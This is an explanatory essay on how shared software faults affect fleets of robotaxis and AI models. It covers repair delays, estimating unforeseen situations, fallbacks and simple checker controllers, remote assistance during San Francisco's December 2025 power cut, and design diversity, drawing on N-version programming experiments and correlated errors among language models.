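Whoever runs an open model can leave out a filter. Businesses that run one for their customers have good reason to install a filter or a corrected version, so publishing either still prevents accidental harm. But it does little against someone who wants the harmful answers, so nearly all the useful testing for faults that such a person could exploit has to happen before the model is published.

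Some customers of hosted models also stay on an old version. Developers often let businesses choose a specific version so that products the businesses have tested don't change without warning. These customers avoid regressions in new releases but keep the old faults until they switch or the developer withdraws the version. Until then, a filter on the developer's servers can protect them if it can detect the fault.

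Correcting an agent's software does not undo what the agent has already done. Claude Code went on editing users' files while it was losing the record of its earlier reasoning. Anthropic compensated subscribers by resetting their usage limits on 23 April 2026, but any bad code from the previous weeks stayed in their projects until somebody found it. Programmers can often restore an earlier copy of a file, but there is no reliable way to call back an email or a payment. A complete repair would therefore also include tracing the affected sessions and telling users what to check.

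### Installation, testing and pausing compared with vehicles

| Stage | Robotaxis | Hosted models | Downloaded models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | 12 to 52 days in Waymo's completed repairs | Minutes in principle, 24 hours for GPT-4o, up to 14 days for Claude's routing fix | Whenever each user chooses, or never |
| Testing after release | Plenty of miles only with a large fleet, but collisions are easy to recognise | Millions of conversations in days, but bad answers are hard to recognise | The developer sees little of how people use the model |
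| Pausing | The car has to stop somewhere safe | The developer can stop the service or substitute an older model | The developer cannot stop it |

Developers can test a language model much more than a self-driving car in the same time. One per cent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users is five million people, who would have 3.6 million conversations in five days if each had one a week. If none of those conversations showed a failure, the rule of three would rule out a fault that occurs more than once in 1.2 million conversations. Waymo's fleet of late 2025 needed 13 days to drive 3.6 million miles. But the calculation works only if testers recognise failures, and in the GPT-4o test users could seem satisfied when the model had failed.

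A hosted model is also easier to pause. A chatbot that stops between messages rarely endangers anyone, whereas a car that stops in traffic may block a street or cause a collision. While Fable 5 was unavailable, its users could switch to the older Opus 4.8. Pausing is less safe when an agent is halfway through moving a company's files, because a half-finished move may be worse than either the old arrangement or the new one.

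## Handling situations that nobody predicted

Every copy in a fleet of identical AI systems has the same faults, and repairs take weeks or months, so the developer seems to need to predict every dangerous situation and prepare the software for it before release.

However, a car could get through unforeseen situations if it could recognize when it didn't know how to proceed and had a simple, safe fallback such as stopping. A household fuse works in a similar way. It protects against overloads that the electrician never imagined, because it reacts to too much current, whatever the cause, and cutting the power is nearly always safe.

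Suppose that a fleet meets u situations per million miles that its software would mishandle. Let d be the chance that a car notices it cannot cope, and a the chance that its fallback then works. The number of failures per million miles is

u(1 − d·a)

If the cars detect 90% of unforeseen situations and the fallback works in 90% of those, it prevents 81% of the failures. If they detect 99% but the fallback works in only half of those, it prevents just under half. The detector and the fallback are also part of the shared software, so if one car fails to detect that a scene is strange, the others will probably miss it too.

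### How much stays unpredicted

An operator can estimate how often something new will happen by applying Good–Turing estimation to its own records. The chance that the next event is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events recorded.

Suppose that engineers have sorted 200 odd events from a fleet's records into kinds.

| Times seen | Kinds | Events |
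|---|---|---|
| Once | 40 | 40 |
| Twice | 20 | 40 |
| Three times or more | 12 | 120 |

The next event has an estimated 20% chance of being a new kind, because 40 of the 200 recorded events are the only ones of their kind. Each of those 40 would have surprised engineers who had seen only the other 199. With so few events, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 29%.

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains that the method can also estimate the chance that the next event belongs to a kind engineers have seen exactly k times. For kinds seen once, this chance is twice the number of kinds seen twice, divided by the total number of events, which adds another 20% here. Two in five future events would therefore be of a kind that engineers have seen at most once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the idea to deployed machine-learning systems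 by counting situations with too few examples as well as those with none.

*STADS* (2018) applies the estimate to automated software testing, where it gives the chance that the next test input will reveal something new. For a fleet, the result depends heavily on how engineers define a kind of event. If they file all 24 entries into construction zones and closed lanes in 2026 under one heading, the estimate is zero, even though the Bay Area cars got in by driving between cones, which was new compared with the ramp closures in Phoenix. The estimate also assumes that events are independent, and seven cars entering the same closure are not. It gives only the total probability of everything unseen, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out, so engineers cannot use it to tell which new situations to expect or how dangerous they will be.

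Koopman has argued since 2018 that rare situations are too numerous to remove one by one. He calls the problem a heavy tail, because many rare events together make up a large share of the risk. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that a heavy tail could defeat a development process of test driving a car and fixing its failures. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk for NASA, he illustrated this with two imaginary worlds. In both, a car has one unsafe surprise per million miles, and the developer tests for a billion miles and fixes every surprise it sees. The last row of the table adds the Good–Turing estimate.

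| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of the same kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | Practically all | 1% |
| Miles per surprise after the fixes | Practically no surprises left | 1.01 million |
| Good–Turing estimate after the test | About 0% | 99% |

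In the second world, a thousand successful repairs make the car only 1% safer. An operator could use the Good–Turing estimate to find out which world its fleet more closely resembles.

A fleet would have to drive 69 billion miles to encounter half of the 100,000 kinds. At six million miles a week, that would take more than 200 years. A million vehicles driving 93 miles a day each could do it in about two years, but their engineers would have to repair an average of 67 new faults a day.

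Koopman's numbers are illustrations. Real surprises vary in how rare they are, and some are related, so one correction can cover many similar scenes, as when a car learns to recognise closed lanes in general. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives reasons why the tail may still be endless. Ordinary objects can combine in new ways, and the world keeps changing. For example, a person, a post and a stop sign can appear together in two scenes that require different behaviour. If the post is fixed, the car has to stop and then go, but if the person is a construction worker holding the post, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round.

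He also defines an edge case as anything insufficiently covered in training, and concludes that any mistake not caused by an equipment defect is an edge case. This makes edge cases central to safety by definition, so their importance is not evidence for a heavy tail. Waymo's 2025 school-bus fault came from a new prediction method feeding an older rule, and more training examples might not have prevented it.

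### Safe fallbacks

Stopping is the usual fallback because a stationary car rarely hits anything. When a car cannot continue, it should reach a stable state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the definition to include a minimum standard. If a car pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he says, it arguably belongs in level 3 of the industry's automation scale, which covers systems that rely on a person to take over. Robotaxi companies claim level 4, which covers systems that do not need a person to take over.

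The flood recall shows that a fallback can fail even when detection works. The car in San Antonio detected, early enough to slow down, that the water might be too deep, but it still drove in. Slowing down is a sensible response to many kinds of doubt, because it gives the sensors more time and halving the speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter. But deep water can carry away even a slow car, so the car needed to stop before reaching it.

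Waymo has not explained why its software kept driving. Most water on roads is shallow, so a car that stopped for all of it would block traffic whenever it rained. NHTSA limits the defect to higher-speed roads, where a car that stops unexpectedly is more likely to cause a rear-end collision. In May 2026 Waymo promised "additional software safeguards" (quoted in Ferrell, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*). It had apparently not finished the remedy by the end of November, which suggests that the right response is harder to design than a simple rule to stop.

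Freeways make the problem worse because a car needs nearly seven times as much distance to brake from 65 mph as from 25 mph, and so do the cars behind it. The shoulder is often the best place to stop, but construction crews may have closed or removed it. If the car has already entered a closed lane, driving on endangers the workers. Stopping there at least keeps the car out of fast traffic, though it may be in the path of work vehicles.

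A vehicle may therefore have to take the safe action earlier, for example by leaving the freeway at the last exit before a stretch with no shoulder. The equivalent for the whole fleet is to stay off freeways, as Waymo did after California's ban in November 2026.

### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Engineers can keep a complex system within limits by adding a much simpler one that can overrule it. In his NASA talk, Koopman calls the two parts the doer and the checker. The doer is the learned software, which plans the route and normally drives. The checker is conventional software that enforces only a few limits, such as a minimum distance to obstacles or a maximum speed. If the doer is about to cross a limit, the checker brakes.

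With this design, engineers don't need to predict why the doer might fail. The checker is also small enough for them to inspect and test thoroughly, so the doer doesn't have to meet such a high standard. Engineers can simplify the checker further by setting its limits tighter than necessary, although it will then sometimes prevent safe actions. Koopman gives the example of an 8.5-tonne experimental military vehicle with a safety-critical speed limiter, but reports no test results for the design.

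*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of a similar design on a self-driving golf cart. A neural network identified people and vehicles in camera images. A separate safety monitor used a laser scanner to check the camera's blind spot for obstacles, and overrode the main system if one came too close. The engineers ran the cart on rollers in a small test room and placed panels printed with pictures of cars in front of it.

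In the tests, the cart's distance measurements varied so much that it sometimes sent a brake command for a panel that was a safe distance away. A single false command brought the cart to a complete stop, because it could not accelerate again until it had stopped. The laser scanner also missed some obstacles in the blind spot or measured their distance poorly, and according to its log, the cart should have stopped much earlier than it did. Neither the blind-spot problems nor the false stops had appeared in the team's fully virtual simulation.

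Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the cart should brake only after several brake signals in a row. If one reading in a thousand were false, independently of the others, requiring three in a row would reduce false stops to one per billion readings. But the same reflection or shadow can spoil several readings in a row, so the improvement would be smaller. Waiting for two more readings also delays braking. At ten readings a second, the delay is 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels 19 feet.

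Early tests of a golf cart made from off-the-shelf parts are weak evidence about a robotaxi, but they do show that a checker is only as good as its sensors. Koopman's own diagram for validating a self-driving car has conventional tests for the control software and a checker for the planning software, but only question marks beside perception.

A checker can also enforce only the limits written into it. A minimum-distance rule might have prevented the collision with the towed pickup in Phoenix, because it does not depend on predicting where the pickup will go. It would not have stopped a car from driving past a school bus when nobody was in the car's path. That would require a separate rule about stop arms, which Waymo added only after the failures.

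### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

A detector of unfamiliar input is meant to determine whether the car has had suitable training for what it sees. It can compare the current scene with the training data in the network's internal representation and raise an alarm if no training example is close. It can also run several separately trained networks and check whether they disagree, or use the driving network's confidence score.

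Koopman distinguishes two kinds of unfamiliar input that a detector has to handle. If the training data contain only dry and wet roads, an icy road is far from both, so a detector has a good chance of flagging it. A damp road lies between the two, and the network may arbitrarily treat it as entirely dry or entirely wet. New combinations of familiar objects are even harder to detect, because every part of the scene looks normal.

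Networks also tend to be overconfident in scenes that they have not learned to handle. In the golf-cart tests, the network often classified a panel printed with a picture of a car as a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture. It frequently detected a car too, but with lower confidence, so a system that used only the highest-confidence answer would have classified the panel as a bed.

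The school-bus fault of 2025 might have escaped every detector of this kind, because school buses were familiar to the software and the scenes may have been ordinary.

### The price of caution

A more sensitive detector catches more dangerous scenes but also causes more false alarms. One false stop per 1,000 miles sounds tolerable to a rider, who would experience it about once in 200 five-mile trips. At that rate, a fleet driving two million miles a week would have 2,000 false stops a week, and a million vehicles each driving 93 miles a day would have 93,000 a day.

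Almost all alarms would be false. If a fleet meets one dangerous surprise per million miles and the detector catches 90% of them, it would raise about 1,100 false alarms for each real one. A remote assistance worker who checked every alarm might well stop expecting any to be real.

Whether the stops are worthwhile depends on how many injuries they cause and how many they prevent. Suppose that one false stop in 10,000 causes an injury, and that one surprise in ten would cause one if the car carried on. At two million miles a week, the false stops would cause 0.2 injuries a week, and stopping for the 1.8 surprises that the detector catches would prevent 0.18. Under these assumptions, stopping does slightly more harm than good. A tenfold reduction in either the number of false stops or their danger would make the detector clearly useful.

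Engineers can do this by matching the response to the strength of the alarm. A car might slow down and leave more space after a weak alarm, pull over after a stronger one, and stop in its lane only if continuing looks worse. The flood case shows that this approach can also fail, because slowing down was the mild response there and it was wrong.

### Models that reason about odd scenes

Language models add knowledge from outside driving. Their training text covers floods, parades and escaped animals, which may be missing from a fleet's recordings. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, could infer that a worker holding a stop sign controls the traffic and choose a suitable response without an example of that exact scene.

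Response time is an obstacle, because if a model takes two seconds to answer, a car at 65 mph travels 190 feet in that time. In 2024 researchers at Stanford University and Nvidia split the work between two stages. The fast stage used a language model's internal representation to compare each scene with the robot's normal experience. If the scene looked odd, a slower model reasoned about which fallback to use, while the controller kept the robot on paths from which every fallback was still possible. In their tests, the fast stage spotted odd scenes better than larger models that reasoned about them in words.

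Other developers have put the reasoning into the driving model itself. Waymo's 2024 research model EMMA produced its planned path as text, but it could process only a few camera images at a time, did not use laser or radar data, and needed a lot of computing power. Alpamayo, which Nvidia released openly for developers in early 2026, generates an explanation along with the path.

A model's explanation can help engineers diagnose a failure, but it may not describe what determined the vehicle's path. A model could describe a flooded road sensibly and still plan a path through the water. Koopman is more generally sceptical, and describes machine learning as "uneven at best at faking common sense". Vision-language models have improved quickly, so his judgement may become outdated. However, good results on recorded or simulated scenes are weak evidence of how a model will handle scenes that nobody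 thought to include in the test.

Sharing one reasoning model across a fleet also creates a new source of shared faults. If the model misreads a particular kind of sign, every car that queries it will get the same wrong advice. A developer could reduce the damage by limiting the model to a few actions that a checker has already found safe, and by never letting it overrule a decision to stop.

### Remote assistance

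Robotaxi companies already rely on human common sense when an unsure car sends a question to remote assistance. Koopman argues that robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without this human help.

Koopman lists four conditions for remote assistance to work. The car has to know when to ask for help. The worker has to understand the scene, including what happened before the car asked. There must be enough time, and the worker must be able to do something about the problem. Finally, workers have to make few enough mistakes, because a car usually can't recognise a wrong answer, as in Austin on 12 January 2026. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026), a set of slides, adds that the car must reduce the danger before it calls for help and stay safe if communications fail.

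Remote assistance can't help with many unforeseen failures because the car doesn't request it. For example, a car may drive into a closed lane without detecting a problem. Time is also short on freeways. A worker may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene, and a car traveling at 65 mph covers more than a third of a mile in 20 seconds.

If cars need help independently of one another, their requests average out, and a modest reserve of workers can handle busy periods. But identical cars that meet the same trigger send the same request at the same time. If workers can answer 100 requests a minute and 110 arrive each minute, 300 cars will be waiting after half an hour, and a new request will take about three minutes to reach a worker.

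### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had anticipated dark lights, and its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. But a car may also request confirmation from remote assistance that it can go.

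Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the power cut. However, a surge in the cars' requests for confirmation created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

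Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and from which, by the commission's definition, they could not continue without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it in the other cases. Requests began to far exceed normal levels at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

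These figures count stops, so the same car could be counted more than once. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that is nearly twice the number of Waymo cars in the area. It reported at least 63 manual retrievals. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if every stop had happened at a dark traffic light, more than three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings would have gone ahead without a long stop.

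Even a small share of failures disrupted emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire, and immobile cars held up public transport seven times, once for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

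The city's timeline also raises doubts about Waymo's. Waymo reported no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours, but at 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. One car in a fleet of hundreds may not count as a notable problem, and this one may not have been waiting at a dark signal. Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, so stopping new rides did not clear the streets quickly.

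The number of requests does not fully explain the backlog. Spread over the six hours before the suspension, 7,000 crossings come to about 20 a minute. If every car had asked for confirmation and each answer had taken 30 seconds, ten of the roughly 70 workers on duty could have handled the average load. The requests may have been concentrated in the last hour, or workers may have needed much longer than 30 seconds in the chaotic traffic. The 7,000 also excludes cars that never got across.

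Smith suggests that poor management of the queue could have lengthened the delays. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers may have had to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car separately could answer a request from a car at the back while the cars ahead were still blocking it.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives a different cause, reporting that the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed. Waymo's filing does not mention a network failure. The network may have failed in some places, but many cars eventually continued, which fits a backlog better than a complete loss of contact. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one.

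Waymo has since made two main changes. An alert now warns staff when questions about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can respond sooner. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing in March 2026 that staff can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there no longer need to ask at every dark light (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also described more training for its hotline staff and a system for prioritizing urgent problems, but it would not disclose its ratio of remote workers to cars.

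Removing unnecessary questions is better than hiring enough people to answer them, because it still works when the fleet grows. But the cars have to receive the message about the power cut. An earthquake could cut power and mobile networks together, and a car without a connection would need to decide by itself what to do, such as treating a dark traffic light as a four-way stop after a set wait. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman says regulators should demand proof that the company can handle an earthquake, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, calls for backup remote operations.

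The next mass stoppage came after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco. Crews had to tow the cars that ran out of battery, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. The reported problem this time was congestion rather than traffic lights, so marking areas with power cuts would not have helped. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, then asked for statewide standards for robotaxis during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

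### Noticing is only half of the problem

The table shows how the two conditions, noticing and a safe action, apply to six of Waymo's failures. Where Waymo has not described what the software detected, the entries are inferred from how the cars behaved.

| Failure | Did the car notice a problem? | Was a safe action available? |
|---|---|---|
| School-bus fault, autumn 2025 | No | Yes, stay stopped |
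| Power cut, December 2025 | Yes | Waiting was safe for one car, but not for hundreds |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Yes, it asked for help | Yes, stay stopped |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Yes | Yes, stop before the water |
| Freeway construction zones, spring 2026 | Apparently not | Often, if the car had noticed before entering |
| Police hand signals, May 2026 | Apparently not, once the officer was out of sight | Yes, stay stopped |

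In three of these six cases, the car detected something unusual and the outcome was still bad, so better detectors alone would not have been enough. But in five of the six, a simple, familiar action would probably have prevented the failure, and Waymo could have made that action available without predicting the exact scene. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out the times a car stopped or requested help and nothing went wrong.

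This is good evidence against the claim that a developer must predict every situation. The developer still has to predict what its fallbacks will do in broad types of places, such as freeways and flooded roads, and what will happen if the whole fleet uses the same fallback at once. Waymo could have tested for the power cut by simulating several hundred cars all requesting help at dark traffic lights, without knowing when or why the lights would fail.

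### What the safety standards require

Two safety standards deal with hazards that developers have not yet identified. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, because the technology has limits or people misuse it. This subject is called safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. The standard classifies situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Developers look for triggers that expose weaknesses, correct them and repeat the search, so that fewer unknown hazardous situations remain.

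ISO 21448 requires developers to have enough evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, but not to find every condition that could trigger hazardous behavior. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that if the distribution of these triggers has a heavy tail, finding enough of them to reach high confidence could cost too much, even for a car that is safe enough. It also notes that the 2019 revision added field monitoring, which the paper describes as essential.

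The remaining risk is hard to estimate because developers need to know how often each trigger occurs. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) points out that crash statistics, weather records and road maintenance reports were not made to measure this, and that triggers can depend on one another. Heavy rain, for example, makes flooding, poor visibility and failed traffic lights all more likely. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) finds that existing methods do little to identify and measure new triggers, and proposes a statistical model that treats unexplained perception errors as a sign of a new trigger.

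UL 4600, a US standard that Koopman helped to write, instead requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard contains long lists of hazards and design problems that developers must consider, but it does not set a required number of test miles or a maximum failure rate. Developers must also monitor whether the assumptions in their argument hold on the road, and revise the argument when they do not.

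Under that approach, the power cut would have contradicted the assumption that remote workers can answer promptly, even though nobody was hurt. An operator could track such assumptions by measuring, for example, the longest wait for an answer when a whole district loses power, or by calculating the Good–Turing estimate for each quarter's odd events. If that estimate stayed high while the fleet grew, engineers would have to rely more on fallbacks and less on repairs for individual situations.

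## Making the copies differ

A fallback works only if the car detects that it needs one, and every car in an identical fleet uses the same software to detect this. One remedy, which engineers call design diversity, is to build the copies or their safety checks differently so that a single trigger does not make them all fail.

An operator can run different software in different vehicles, so that a towed pickup might fool half the fleet but not the rest. It can also equip each vehicle with two or more separately built systems, called channels, that check each other. Or it can install releases on different dates, so that the fleet always runs a mixture of old and new software.

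### Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 cases

Suppose a car has two channels that each misjudge one scene in 1,000, and the car fails only when both are wrong. If the channels err independently, the car fails in one scene in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

Now suppose that neither channel fails in 99% of scenes, but each fails in 10% of the remaining 1%, the hard scenes. Each channel still fails once in 1,000 scenes overall. In a hard scene, both fail with a probability of 10% × 10%, or 1%. Since 1% of scenes are hard, the channels fail together once in 10,000 scenes, a hundred times as often as in the independent case. This can happen even if the teams that built the channels worked without any contact.

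Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this with a formula based on work by Eckhardt and Lee in the 1980s. Let a and b be the two channels' chances of failing in a particular scene, and let E stand for the average over all scenes. The probability of a joint failure is

E[a] · E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive if scenes that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. In the example, the product of the averages contributes one joint failure per million scenes and the covariance contributes 99.

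| Relation between the channels | Joint failures per million scenes |
|---|---|
| Each has its own hard scenes, with no overlap | 0 |
| Independent | 1 |
| The same 1% of scenes are hard for both | 100 |
| Identical software | 1,000 |

Channels with different weaknesses can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes pairs of faults in nuclear reactor software that never caused a joint failure. One program's error always produced a 1 and the other's always a 0, so the two programs could not both be wrong at once.

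### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave one specification to 27 students at two American universities and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program was for a simple anti-missile system and had to check whether simulated radar points met 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

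A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared 241 outputs per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together, about ten times the 126 cases their individual failure rates would predict if they failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

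Many of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the programs. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities.

Supporters of N-version programming, which runs several separately written programs and takes the majority's answer, criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. One objection was that the programmers were students rather than professional developers, but the programmer with the most experience of such systems also made several of the shared mistakes. A stronger objection comes from Bishop's analysis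 of the task. The task's logic can hide an error in one condition until all the others are false, and this happens in the same cases for every program, so the task may be close to a worst case for joint failures.

Separate development still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson's tables show how many cases made exactly two programs fail, exactly three and so on, which is enough to calculate averages for pairs and groups of three. The average program failed in 702 of the million cases. The average pair failed together in 13, which is 36 times the number expected if programs failed independently but less than a fiftieth of the average for a single program. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly put the average gain from diversity at one or two orders of magnitude, based on this experiment and a programming competition with thousands of entrants.

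The gain varies from task to task. Bishop reports that in a NASA experiment with 20 versions of an aircraft guidance program, majority voting among three versions reduced failures by a factor of only four. In a later flight-control experiment with better specifications and stricter testing, the factor was about 13.

### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The study used five agent systems running a total of 23 language models, and each model was asked to write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million new cases, 27 of these programs never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. At least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures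 had been independent.

Geometry was again the main cause. Many agents tested whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by calculating the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Using a different agent or programming language often made no difference. Ron and colleagues could compare the failures of 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, and 87 of those pairs failed on exactly the same cases.

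Ron and colleagues still consider the method useful, because majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that improvement came from errors that few programs shared. The published totals fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 cases, which would account for 157 of the average program's 387 failures. Voting eliminated almost all of the other 230 failures but reduced the 157 only to 131, because in 31% of the possible groups of three, at least two programs had the common mistake and outvoted any program that was right.

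### Why different AI models make the same errors

Language models from different companies also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models may therefore become less diverse as developers improve them.

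*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an October 2026 test in which the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made errors independently, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting cannot identify which one.

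These figures probably overstate the shared blind spots, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and the test itself is sometimes wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models missed, and attributed some of the agreement to flaws in the test. Multiple-choice questions are also very different from driving.

Shared training data and similar methods both make errors more alike. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of model on the same images. Two convolutional networks, a common type of image network, made strongly correlated errors, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of other kinds of model. Using a different method can therefore make errors less alike even when the training data are the same, although these models were small and not tuned for accuracy.

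Some inputs are also hard for any system. A police officer hidden behind passing traffic is invisible to a car's cameras, whichever company wrote the software. Only information beyond the current camera images, such as a memory of where the officer stood a second ago, can help.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call the use of the same algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled this in 2021 for companies hiring from one pool of applicants. Each company can use a shared algorithm's ranking or its own, less accurate judgement. In some cases, every company has an incentive to use the algorithm, yet together they hire weaker candidates than if none had used it. Once one company has hired the algorithm's top candidate, the next gets the second choice from the same ranking instead of a candidate chosen by independent judgement.

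Kim and colleagues studied a related problem by simulating 20 companies that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With independent random rankings, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each company used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference.

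The hiring model is of little use for understanding most road accidents. Its loss arises because the companies compete for the same people, whereas one car illegally passing a school bus does not make another car more likely to do so. If such failures simply add up, identical software makes their number vary more but does not raise the average. The model also leaves out crashes and repairs.

It is more relevant to traffic jams, such as the one during San Francisco's power cut, because each waiting car can delay the others. It also shows that the best choice for each company may not be the best for all of them. If every robotaxi company licensed the same highly accurate software, each might have fewer crashes, but one fault could take every robotaxi in a city out of service.

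### Two generations of Waymo hardware

Waymo's fleet already contains two generations of hardware, the fifth and the sixth, but NHTSA lists both in the flood recall. Rivers found that the closed-lane recall of November 2026 also covered both.

Different sensors could hardly have prevented the flood failure, because the car detected the water but responded wrongly. If both generations use the same rule for deep water, they will make the same mistake.

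Waymo may have included sixth-generation cars in the recalls because they run similar software, so the recalls do not prove that those cars failed on the road. NHTSA's report on the earlier construction-zone recall lists only the fifth generation. The newer cars may have handled those zones better, or they may have driven on freeways too little for the fault to appear, and the public record doesn't show which explanation is correct.

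### Different release dates

Keeping part of a fleet on older software limits the harm from a fault that a new release introduces. If Waymo had kept half its fleet on the last release without the school-bus fault, it could have expected about six citations instead of 12.

The mixture would also have helped engineers find the cause, because they could have suspected the new release without replaying any scenes. If the release had nothing to do with the violations, the chance that all six came from the half of the fleet running it would be one in 64.

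However, like a staged rollout, a mixture of releases does not protect against a fault that every release contains. Cars on the older release also wait longer for routine corrections, and engineers have to adapt and test any urgent fix for both releases.

A permanent mixture is therefore most useful for large changes, such as a new prediction method. For small corrections, a staged rollout gives much of the same protection without keeping two releases in service indefinitely.

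### What a mixed fleet costs

Suppose that an operator divides its fleet equally among V separately developed versions. Each version has as many faults as a single shared version would have had, and none of the faults overlap. One fault now affects only N/V vehicles, but there are V times as many faults to find. If the operator acts after k failures from each fault and then takes T days to repair it, the expected total is

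V · k + N · m · r · T

With one version it is k + N·m·r·T, where N is the number of vehicles, m their daily mileage and r the failures per mile. The table uses the school-bus rate for r, a repair time T of 18 days, and k = 12.

| Fleet | One version | Four versions |
|---|---|---|
| 4,488 vehicles | 18 failures | 54 failures |
| 1,000,000 vehicles | About 1,410 failures | About 1,450 failures |

Splitting the small fleet triples the expected number of failures, because the operator has to discover four faults separately and each appears only a quarter as often. Splitting the large fleet hardly changes the total, but it spreads the failures over four episodes that each affect a quarter of the vehicles. This assumes engineers can repair four systems as quickly as one, which is optimistic.

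Evidence also accumulates more slowly. With four versions, a fleet driving six million miles a week would need about 17 days instead of four to show that a fix for the school-bus fault has helped any one version. Each version needs its own regression tests, safety case and recall reports.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N independent versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as one, and that language models have made programs much cheaper to write. But language models have not reduced the number of miles needed to test a driving system. For Waymo or Tesla, this testing and collecting training data are likely to matter more than the price of writing code.

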